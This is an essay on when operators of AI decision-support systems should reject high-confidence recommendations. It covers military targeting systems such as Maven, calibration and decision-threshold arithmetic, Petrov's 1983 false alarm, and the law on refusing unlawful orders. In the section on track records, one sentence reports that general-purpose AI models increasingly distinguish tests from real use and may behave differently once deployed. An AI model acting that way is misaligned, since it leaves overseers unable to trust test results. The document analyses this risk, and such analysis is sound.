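# When human operators should refuse an AI system's high-confidence recommendations

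## What is an operator deciding when an AI system recommends an action?

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action. Armed forces use such systems to choose targets, hospitals use them to help diagnose patients, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The operator is the person with the authority to act on the recommendation, change it or reject it, such as a commander, analyst, doctor or judge. Most of a good system's recommendations are right, which makes it hard for the operator to know when to reject one.

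An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a case that illustrates most of the problem. At 02:47, an Australian commander receives a recommendation to strike a target, with a confidence of 0.94, from a system supplied by a coalition partner. The target is one of seven on a list that the operations centre has been working on since the previous shift. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, have spent sixteen hours building a picture of daily activity around it. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice.

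The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or to Australia's. The officer pauses for two seconds before answering. The commander then radios the partner's intelligence staff with an improvised question and authorises the strike. It goes without problems and civilian damage stays within the estimate, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

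The scene is illustrative, with no place, date or named system, though its author writes as someone "who has been in the room". The author complains that Australia's published doctrine (the official guidance on how soldiers should act, including rules, procedures and training) had no settled standard for that moment, so the commander had to invent a procedure and was lucky that it was a good one. If the 0.94 was accurate, 94 in 100 such recommendations would identify a genuine target whether or not anybody asked a question over the radio. A clean strike is therefore very weak evidence that the commander decided well.

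### What happens before the ninety seconds

By the time a commander gets a yes-or-no question, the software has already narrowed the options considerably. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a typical sequence. Analysts ask the system to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the damage to nearby civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. Then new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The munition now available has a larger blast radius, which changes the damage estimate. The commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the chance of the target escaping against the added risk to civilians.

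The operator at the end of this process does make a choice, but only among the options on the screen. Refusing a bad option does not bring back a better one that the software ranked too low to show. For this reason, Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject the common assumption that such systems leave human judgment intact because they only advise. They also point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover these systems. If that is right, and if the partner was the United States, the question "their standard or ours?" may have had no clear answer on the partner's side either.

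### What 0.94 means

A confidence score is the probability a system attaches to its own output, so the commander needs to know what that output is. The Cove's scene doesn't specify it. The 0.94 might be the probability that an object in an image is a rocket launcher, that a particular man is inside, or that the whole site is a military target. These probabilities can differ widely. For example, software can identify a truck with near certainty but have very little evidence of whose it is. From here on, we assume that the target is a building and that 0.94 is the probability that it is a military target.

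An operator can take that number at face value only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its results. In a well-calibrated system, 94% of the cases scored 0.94 turn out right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts rain with 90% confidence when only 70% of those days turn out wet. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident in this way. If the partner's system were off by the same twenty points, its recommendations scored 0.94 would be right only 74% of the time, and about one building in four would be the wrong one instead of one in seventeen.

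Calibration is different from accuracy. When Nizri and colleagues corrected the confidence scores of their own rain model, the average gap between stated confidence and results fell from about nine percentage points to under one. The share of correct forecasts barely changed, staying just below 80%, but a person using the corrected model had a much better idea of how far to trust each forecast.

Even a well-calibrated score describes a batch of cases, while the commander at 02:47 has to decide about one building, which either is a military target or is not. The score may also be based on cases unlike this one. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology, warn that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that data about combat are scarce. A system whose scores were accurate in last year's exercises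 may be badly miscalibrated in a new country against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Nobody can check that in ninety seconds, so someone has to have checked it beforehand, and the commander has to know the result.

### Recommendations and orders

The commander in the scene has received a recommendation to strike, but nobody has ordered it. An order comes from a person with authority over the recipient, and a soldier who refuses a lawful one can expect punishment. Software has no authority over anyone, so a commander who declines its recommendation is not disobeying an order.

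It is less clear what an operator is deciding when a superior has ordered subordinates to follow the system's recommendations. Suppose a general orders units to strike anything the system scores above 0.9 unless they have clear evidence against it. Each high score then triggers an order the general gave in advance, and a commander who refuses may be disobeying the general, even though the recommendation looks the same on the screen as ordinary advice.

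Something close to this may have happened in Gaza, where Israel's military used a system called Lavender to search for suspected combatants. According to early reports, operators approved targets within seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those reports were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. The details remain in dispute. But if that account is right, someone made the most important decision when setting the threshold, before any particular name came up.

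### Three grounds for an override

An override is an operator's decision, for any reason, not to do what the system recommends. The reasons fall into three kinds, and the system's confidence score of 0.94 bears differently on each.

**The facts look wrong.** The operator suspects that this is one of the six cases in a hundred. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike that raises this question. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, detection software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. The survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm, says they were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in concluding that it was an enemy's. An operator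 who doubts that conclusion is disputing a matter of fact, so a reliable score is evidence against the doubt, provided it measures confidence in that conclusion and not just in the detection. To have good reason to override the system, the operator needs information that it lacked or a reason to think the score is inaccurate.

**The act looks unlawful.** Suppose the building is an enemy headquarters, as the system indicated, but forty families are sheltering on the floors above. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A 0.94 probability that the building is a military target does not settle whether the harm would be excessive. Even if software could forecast the number of deaths exactly, someone would still have to make that judgment.

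An operator may refuse on moral grounds, believing that the act is wrong even if the facts are right. Suppose the system recommends striking a barracks full of sleeping conscripts, a ceasefire begins at dawn, and the commander is sure that none of them will fight again. Enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets even when asleep, so the legal officer may well clear the strike. A commander who refuses here accepts the system's facts, so raising its confidence score from 0.94 to 0.99 would give them no reason to reconsider, though it would give a good one to an operator who doubted the facts.

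Operators will often override a recommendation both because they object to the action and because they doubt the data. An officer who finds a strike repugnant may also find it easier to tell a superior that the data look thin. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" will not distinguish moral objections from doubts about the data.

### Pausing, checking and passing the decision up

The commander at 02:47 paused to ask for verification, which left the decision open until something changed, whereas a refusal would have settled it. The value of verification depends on who answers. The commander checked with the same intelligence staff who built up the picture of the target, which might catch a slip, such as a wrong grid reference, but does not provide a second opinion. Passing the decision up to someone with more authority makes sense if the doubt is about the law or the rules, but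 less so if it is about the facts and the superior is looking at the same screen with less time left.

In most hospitals and courtrooms, refusing a recommendation and delaying the decision are distinct options. A doctor can order another scan, and a judge can adjourn. When an operator has only ninety seconds to decide, the difference narrows, because a delay past the deadline has the same effect as a refusal. Delay is usually the cautious choice when the recommendation is to bomb a building, but when it is to shoot down an incoming missile, waiting may kill people.

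### Where such systems are in use

The largest military example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for sorting through drone footage. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models find possible targets and mark them with a yellow box. A user checks the label, selects the target and sees a ranked choice of aircraft or other weapons, compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same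 program. Anthropic's language model Claude was added to the system in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Claude let commanders generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. The Pentagon moved to replace Claude in 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over terms of use.

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, made Maven routine. CSIS credits it with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense officials put the number at more than 2,000 for the first 96 hours (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*) and 13,000 for the first 38 days (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The 38-day figure averages about one target every four minutes, but many teams were working in parallel, so we can't infer from it how long anyone spent on a given target.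 The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, and the Pentagon's contract ceiling with Palantir for the technology is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

All of these numbers measure speed or volume. None measures how often identifications were correct, which an operator would need to know to judge how far to trust a recommendation. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one, while news organisations documented destroyed civilian sites, including a primary school in Minab where more than 170 people died. It is unclear whether AI played any part in that strike.

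Civilian systems follow the same pattern more slowly. A clinical tool might estimate the probability that a mole is cancerous and leave the biopsy decision to the doctor. Showing the doctor a confidence score seems to help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier research in which diagnoses were more accurate when AI advice came with scores than when it did not. Court tools typically estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or face a new arrest, and the judge sees that estimate before deciding on bail.

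### Why the operator's position is awkward

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in a March 2026 video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). This protects against the system's mistakes only if the humans sometimes reject its recommendations. An operator who accepts every recommendation adds a slight delay but doesn't change the results. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One fear is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

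Telling operators to refuse more often is a poor remedy, because people also reject a machine's advice when it is more reliable than the alternative. This is called algorithm aversion, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A laboratory experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a milder version. Participants saw answers from an AI that had been right about 76% of the time, and they were told so, but their own final answers were right about 50% of the time. Seeing the AI's answers helped them, but they would probably have done much better by copying them.

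An operator who often refuses high-confidence recommendations from a well-calibrated system will usually be wrong to do so. Suppose the system makes a hundred recommendations, all scored 0.94, and six are wrong. An operator who refuses twenty because the facts look wrong will be mistaken at least fourteen times, even if all six errors are among them. An operator who picks twenty at random will be mistaken about nineteen times. Anyone who refuses more than twelve must be wrong more often than right.

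This doesn't apply to the commander who spares the sleeping conscripts, because that refusal never depended on the system being mistaken. But an operator who doubts the facts may have reason to keep refusing even if most of those refusals turn out to be wrong. Fourteen needless refusals might be acceptable if they come with sparing six buildings wrongly identified as targets. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and whether the operator has any way to tell the six from the other ninety-four.

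## When is it rational to override an advisor that is usually right?

An operator who doubts the facts has to weigh two possible mistakes against each other. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is right. Let W be the cost of acting on a wrong one, such as bombing a school that the software took for a headquarters. Let M be the cost of not acting on a right one, such as leaving a real headquarters to direct the next attack. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Refusing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better only if (1 − p)W is smaller than pM, which rearranges to:

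p > W/(W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the operator should follow any advisor that is right more than half the time. If striking the wrong building is twenty times as bad as missing a target, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952. A score of 0.94 is below that, even if it is perfectly calibrated. If M is the harm of missing a target, the expected harm is 1.2M (0.06 × 20M) from acting and 0.94M from refusing, so the operator should refuse even though the recommendation is very probably right.

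By the same formula, it can be rational to act on a recommendation that is probably wrong. If failing to stop a real missile is twenty times as bad as firing an interceptor at a flock of birds, the threshold is 1/21, so the operator should fire at anything with more than about a 5% chance of being a missile.

At a score of 0.94, acting and refusing break even when W is about 15.7 times M. Nobody can measure the harm of destroying a school that precisely, and who should set W and M is partly a moral question. But the formula does show how much an inflated score matters, since the break-even ratio drops to 2.8 if recommendations scored 0.94 are right only 74% of the time.

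Pausing to check is a third option, but the delay has its own expected loss, which includes the chance that the target gets away. A check that always reveals the truth is worth making if that loss is smaller than the expected loss from the better of the other two options, which in this example is refusing, at 0.94M. The check would therefore be worth making even if the delay did almost as much harm as losing the target. Checks are most valuable when the score is near the threshold. If the score were 0.999, the expected loss from acting would be only 0.02M, and hardly any delay would be worthwhile.

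### Evidence that the system lacks

Suppose an interpreter who grew up nearby tells the commander that dozens of bicycles stand outside the building every weekday morning, and that this is true of 2% of military sites and 50% of schools. Take 1,000 buildings scored 0.94, of which 940 are military, and assume for simplicity that the other 60 are all schools. Bicycles will stand outside about 19 of the military sites and 30 of the schools. Only 19 of those 49 buildings are military, so p has fallen from 0.94 to about 0.39.

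Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer more quickly. A probability of 0.94 means odds of 15.7 to 1 that the building is military. Bicycles are 25 times as common at schools as at military buildings, so the commander divides the odds by 25 and gets 0.63 to 1, a probability of 0.39. At that probability, the strike makes sense only if hitting a school does less harm than losing a target.

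Dividing by 25 is valid only if the system has not already used the bicycles. If it has, then 94% of the buildings that look like this one *and have bicycles outside* are military, and dividing by 25 counts the same evidence twice. The 60 schools in the batch may also be unusual, perhaps half empty or with army trucks parked next door, because they are the ones the system misclassified. If only 10% of them have bicycles outside, p falls to 0.76 instead of 0.39. The commander therefore needs to know what went into the score, which the 0.94 alone does not show.

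The point about private information goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person who knew this would drop the formula, because the injury is too rare for the formula to include and will almost certainly keep him at home.

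Meehl did not mean this as a general licence to overrule formulas. In most of the studies he reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the clinician, and he worried that clinicians would find broken-leg exceptions too often. He also held that statistics about a group bear on decisions about an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl later replied with the example of someone who must play one round of Russian roulette and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The choice matters even though the player pulls the trigger only once. Group statistics likewise matter to the commander deciding about a single building, unless the commander knows something that sets this building apart.

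A feeling that the recommendation is strange does not count as a broken leg. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, describes a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that shocked expert commentators during a 2016 match of the board game Go. One expert called it simply bad, but later commentary judged that it had won the game. Simpson expects military systems to produce similarly surprising recommendations, and thinks much of the systems' advantage will come from them. An operator who vetoes whatever looks odd would lose that advantage. Still, an experienced officer's unease may come from a real cue that the officer can't yet name, which is a good reason to pause and look for it.

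### A thousand recommendations

Few operators get evidence as clear as a broken leg. A more typical reviewer is somewhat better than chance at spotting errors. Suppose she sees 1,000 recommendations from a system that is right 94% of the time. She catches half of the 60 errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the 940 correct recommendations. That makes 30 good overrides and 47 bad ones, so 61% of her overrides are mistakes. Together, they lower the share of correct decisions from 94% to 92.3%.

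Whether she is worth having depends on W and M again. With W at twenty times M, the three possible policies compare like this:

| Policy | Wrong targets struck | Real targets missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 60 | 0 | 1,200M |
| Refuse every recommendation | 0 | 940 | 940M |
| Follow all except those she vetoes | 30 | 47 | 647M |

The operator's refusals prevent 30 wrong strikes but also miss 47 real targets. This is better than following every recommendation if a wrong strike is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed target. If a wrong strike is more than about 30 times as bad, refusing every recommendation is better still.

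Each of her refusals also makes sense on its own. A recommendation she vetoes has a 47 in 77 chance of being right, or 0.61, far below the threshold of 0.952. One she lets through has a 0.967 chance, which is above the threshold. Her review means that 923 of the system's recommendations justify a strike, whereas none did without it.

If a superior later reviews her vetoes and reprimands her for each mistaken one, he will reprimand her for 47 of the 77. She will probably learn to veto only when she is nearly certain, and some of the 30 wrong targets will then be hit. Her mistakes may also be more noticeable than her successes, since the enemy can later attack from a headquarters she spared, while lessons continue as usual at a school she spared.

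It would be fairer to compare her with someone who vetoed 77 recommendations at random. That person would catch four or five errors, and she caught 30. But this comparison requires many cases, and someone has to find out what was really in the buildings.

Suppose the operator can radio for a check as good as this reviewer's. With the same figures, the average loss per recommendation falls from 0.94M for refusing outright to about 0.65M, before counting the delay. The call is worth making if a real target has less than about a one-in-three chance of escaping in the meantime.

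### When a track record stops being evidence

All of these sums depend on the 94% being correct. A record of past accuracy is evidence about the next case only if the next case resembles the old ones. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that models which had been good at predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. It also gives the example that software trained to find flooded buildings in aerial photographs of Houston may not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. An operator may have no way of noticing the problem, because the screen can still show 0.94.

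Old data cause a similar problem even when the landscape stays the same. If a headquarters moved out last week and displaced families moved in, a score based on last month's images may be accurate only for the building's previous use.

Unlike the weather, an enemy can change its behavior in response to a prediction. If it works out that antennas and parked trucks raise a building's score, it can hide them or park the trucks beside a clinic. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting where an enemy will move to predicting an opponent's next choice in rock, paper, scissors. More data can't remove that kind of uncertainty. A good record may even make the problem worse, since an enemy has more to gain from fooling a system that everyone trusts.

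When failures are rare, a system's record is usually too short to establish its reliability. A system that fails once in every hundred uses still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 uses without an error. Records from testing may also mislead if the system contains a general-purpose AI model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says it has become more common for such models to distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently once deployed.

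Finally, the people checking a recommendation may make the same mistakes as the system. Two checkers who each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent. If both rely on the same misleading satellite image, they may still miss one in ten. Agreement between the software, the partner's intelligence staff and the commander's own analysts is weak evidence that a recommendation is right if they all depend on one source.

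American officers had better evidence to turn to in November 1979, when their warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The cause was software that simulated such an attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, which corrects press reports of a wrongly loaded tape. At least ten fighters took off. But within minutes, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers had gone through the raw satellite data and checked with the early-warning radars, both of which were sources outside the computer display in doubt.

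### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, where his job was to validate alerts from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren went off and the screen showed an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

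He was right. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a Montana missile base fooled the satellite's infrared sensors. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the reflected light reached the sensors. The Soviet military had brought the satellites into its command system only that year, so it had very little experience of how they behaved in such conditions.

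The best argument for Petrov's decision is the base rate of attacks, meaning how often they happen. Suppose that even in that tense autumn the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and that the new system produced a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm would then be a hundred times more likely to be false than real, so the probability of an attack would be about 1%. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If an attack were ten times more likely, the probability that an alarm was real would still be only about 9%. A rating of "highest" presumably meant that the signal looked very much like a missile, and could hardly have taken into account how rarely anyone starts a nuclear war.

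The number of alerts could easily have misled him. If each false alert had a 1 in 1,000 chance and they were independent, five in a row would make an attack look certain. But they weren't independent, because sunlight reflecting off clouds caused all of them. The 28 or 29 automatic checks that the alert had passed probably all examined the same signal, in which case they weren't independent either. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

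Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so a launch of five looked wrong to him. This was good evidence of a false alarm, because a glitch is much more likely than a real attack to trigger a report of exactly five missiles. He also knew that ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. That evidence was weaker than it sounds, because the radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so the radar screens would also have been empty in the first minutes of a real attack.

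Petrov may have been right partly by luck. He never claimed to have been sure. "I was only 50/50," he said in an Associated Press interview that appeared in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*. He didn't know about the reflections, and his belief about how the Americans would attack could have been wrong. He also thought his colleagues, who unlike him had only military training, would have passed the alarm on.

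Even at 50/50 odds, the threshold formula supports Petrov's decision if a false report of an attack was worse than a late report of a real one. In 1983 it probably was, though both errors were less dangerous than the popular story suggests. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, told the AP that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation. Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers behind the sunlight explanation, goes further in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). He says that nobody would have launched anything on that information, that false alarms were fairly common, and that Petrov was several layers below anyone who could order a launch. Podvig still admires him for having the courage to contradict a computer system that the Soviet military was very proud of.

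Petrov made a good decision on weak evidence, though he probably did not save the world single-handedly. He can be faulted for reporting a malfunction as a fact when he thought the odds were even. His superiors needed to know how unsure he was, although officers under that much pressure might have taken "even odds" as confirmation of an attack.

### How accurate is the stated confidence of current AI models?

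Modern systems express confidence as a number rather than a word like "highest". The most recent evidence on the accuracy of such numbers comes from language models that researchers asked to state their confidence. Image-recognition systems compute their scores differently, so these results do not apply directly to the scores on a targeting screen.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on how hard the questions were. Nearly all the models were underconfident on fairly easy science and reading questions, but they tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got only 59% right.

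In one of the six sets, the models had to guess the age at which a person would die and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. On the hardest version, they put that probability at 34%, but just under 10% of their guesses were close enough. People show the same pattern. If it holds for targeting software, a score of 0.94 is less reliable for a half-collapsed building under cloud than for an intact one on a clear day.

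Newer models vary a lot in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the fifteen did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. Those five are better evidence that a capable model can have poor confidence scores than the paper's own example. The paper stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models it compares are the ones that tied at 0.103.

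The most lopsided result comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed those that someone had already solved or that had faulty statements, which left 87. The model's stated probabilities implied that it would resolve about 54 of these. It resolved nine, which is impressive as mathematics but shows that the model was badly overconfident.

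Even so, the forecasts contained useful information. The model resolved 24% of the problems to which it had given a probability of at least 0.75, and 7% of the rest. Its scores were reasonable for choosing which problems to try first, but very bad at predicting whether an attempt would succeed. A good ranking may be enough for a commander choosing between seven targets, but deciding whether to strike at all requires an accurate estimate of p, because the threshold formula can't be applied to a ranking.

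The way the model picked its problems probably made its overconfidence worse. Anyone who selects cases for their high scores will tend to pick ones whose scores are too high by mistake. A targeting system that shows commanders only its top-ranked buildings selects in the same way, so its scores could be accurate on average across a city and still be inflated for the few buildings it shows.

At the other extreme, some models' confidence scores barely distinguish one case from another. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small language models (three to nine billion parameters) that report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right. An operator would learn almost nothing about the case at hand from such a score.

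### How people read the number

Even an accurate confidence score helps only if the operator understands it. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight regular users of AI chatbots, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the proportion of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she didn't need to. This belief would be dangerous in an operator, because a high score would become a reason to skip the check meant to catch the system's errors.

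A sample of eight people is too small to show how common each reading is. The same researchers' experiment with 5,151 participants found that confidence and source labels had only a small effect on how people judged a chatbot's answer, and that the effect vanished once people learned whether the answer was correct. Other results also suggest that people don't use stated confidence much. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Nizri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's accuracy affected trust more than its confidence in individual cases did. If operators behave the same way, a good overall record could lead them to accept recommendations that the system has marked as doubtful.

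People can learn to correct a miscalibrated system under the right conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, from little besides its stated confidence. Among those who got an overconfident AI, the share of correct judgments rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Learning was much harder for those who got a reversed confidence scale, on which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of them never learned to interpret it.

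A reversed scale could arise in war, because an enemy who plants decoys is trying to produce one. The participants found out after every judgment whether the AI had been right, an advantage few commanders have. A commander may wait months to learn what was in a building, and may never find out if the decision was to leave it alone.

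## When does the law require a soldier to refuse an order?

If a general orders an operator to follow a recommendation, the operator may be punished for disobedience for rejecting it. But a soldier who obeys an unlawful order can be guilty of murder.

A soldier has to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that a person of ordinary understanding would see was against the law. A soldier on trial for an unlawful killing may raise the superior orders defence, claiming that he is not criminally liable because a superior told him to do it. *The History of the Defence of Superior Orders* (Takemura, 2015) recounts how differently lawyers have treated this claim. Lassa Oppenheim, a leading international lawyer of the early 1900s, thought that an order always excused the subordinate and that only the superior was liable. The Allies decided at Nuremberg that an order never excused the subordinate.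 Most national courts now hold that an order excuses the soldier unless it was manifestly unlawful.

Most of the law on refusing orders comes from trials of people who obeyed them. These trials address whether a court should excuse a soldier afterwards, which is a different question from whether he should have refused at the time.

### The lifeboats of the Llandovery Castle

On June 27, 1918, the German submarine U-86 torpedoed the British hospital ship Llandovery Castle in the Atlantic. The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, knew it was a hospital ship, and his navy's orders forbade attacking hospital ships in that area, but he suspected it was carrying American airmen or munitions. He questioned survivors from one of the lifeboats, found no evidence for his suspicion, and then had the lifeboats shelled, apparently to hide what he had done. Of the 258 people aboard, 24 survived.

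Patzig disappeared before he could stand trial. In July 1921 the German Supreme Court in Leipzig convicted two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, of helping him commit manslaughter. The judges said that a subordinate need not question orders and can normally assume they are legal, unless everybody, including the accused, knows beyond doubt that the order is illegal. They thought such orders were rare, but this was one of them, since any naval officer knew that killing defenceless people in lifeboats was illegal. They added that Patzig would have had to give up his plan if his officers had refused. But defying a submarine commander would have taken exceptional resolve, so the court gave them only four years each.

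Six weeks earlier, the same court had acquitted Karl Neumann, who had torpedoed another hospital ship, the Dover Castle, killing six men. A 1921 press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past quotes a semi-official German statement that he was acquitted solely because he had obeyed an order. Neumann's superiors had told him that the Allies were misusing hospital ships, so he could believe that the attack was a lawful reprisal. Dithmar and Boldt had no comparable reason to believe that attacking people in lifeboats was lawful.

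*When Justice Is Left to the Losers* (Neuner, 2014) reports that both officers escaped from detention and that the court quashed their convictions in a closed session in 1928. They also received compensation for the time they had served. Later courts nevertheless adopted the reasoning of the 1921 judgment.

### Nuremberg and the "moral choice"

The Allies wrote a stricter rule for the trial of the main Nazi leaders. *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders* (Colangelo, 2018) quotes Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, which provides that a superior's order "shall not free" a defendant "from responsibility" but may reduce the punishment. The rule made sense for these defendants, who were senior men accused of enormous crimes. If obedience had excused them, they could have passed nearly all the blame up to Hitler, who was dead.

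The tribunal softened the rule slightly in its 1946 judgment, holding that the true test was whether a moral choice had been possible. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, included this test in its summary of the Nuremberg principles. Under Principle IV, an order does not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

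The condition in Principle IV separates obedience from coercion. A soldier who shoots prisoners because his captain told him to has a choice, but one with a gun to his own head may not. Judge Antonio Cassese drew the same line in 1997 in the case of Dražen Erdemović, who had helped to shoot prisoners near Srebrenica and said that he would have died if he had refused. As Takemura reports, Cassese held that a subordinate must refuse a manifestly illegal order that comes without a threat to life or limb. If the superior repeats the order with such a threat, the relevant defence is duress, not superior orders. But most of the appeal judges disagreed with Cassese about how far duress could help Erdemović. They held that it could reduce a soldier's sentence for killing innocent people but could not acquit him. On that view, Principle IV offers less protection than its wording suggests.

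American judges at Nuremberg later tried officers further down the hierarchy. In the Einsatzgruppen case, the defendants had led mobile units that shot around a million people, most of them Jews, behind the Eastern Front. They said they had been carrying out Hitler's orders. The judges replied that a soldier is a reasoning agent, not a machine, and owes obedience only to lawful orders. They would consider duress only if the threat was imminent, real and inevitable, and only if the defendant did not agree with the order's purpose.

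The High Command case concerned generals who had passed on criminal orders, such as the order to kill captured Soviet political officers. The judges held that a field commander could generally presume his orders were lawful, and that he was not a criminal for misjudging a disputable point of law. But these orders were "obviously criminal", and no general needed a legal adviser to tell him so, according to a passage quoted by the legal scholar Or Bassok in *Missing in Action* (2016). So the judges considered how obvious the crime was, even though they worked under a rule that following orders is never an excuse.

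A British court in Hamburg had reasoned similarly in 1945, in a case very like that of the Llandovery Castle. The crew of the submarine U-852 had sunk the Greek steamer Peleus, then fired machine guns and thrown grenades at the survivors and their rafts. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Peleus Trial* (1947) records the advice of the Judge Advocate, the court's legal adviser. He accepted that no sailor carries a library of international law, and said it might have been unfair to blame subordinates if the case had depended on a difficult legal question. But he said it must have been obvious "to the most rudimentary intelligence" that shooting helpless survivors was illegal.

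One of the accused, the engineer Hans Lenz, told his commander that he disagreed with the order and went below. When he came back up, he saw a sailor about to fire. Lenz thought the man unworthy of carrying out such an order, so he took the machine gun from him and fired it himself. The court sentenced him to life imprisonment. His objection may have helped save him from the firing squad, which shot the commander and two others, but it was no defence to firing the gun.

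### The black flag at Kafr Qasim

In October 1956, just before its war in Sinai, Israel imposed an early curfew on Arab villages inside its borders. Major Shmuel Melinki of the Border Police ordered his officers to kill anyone who broke it. Many villagers were away at work and did not know about the curfew. In the village of Kafr Qasim, police shot people as they came home, killing 43 by Bassok's count, including women and children.

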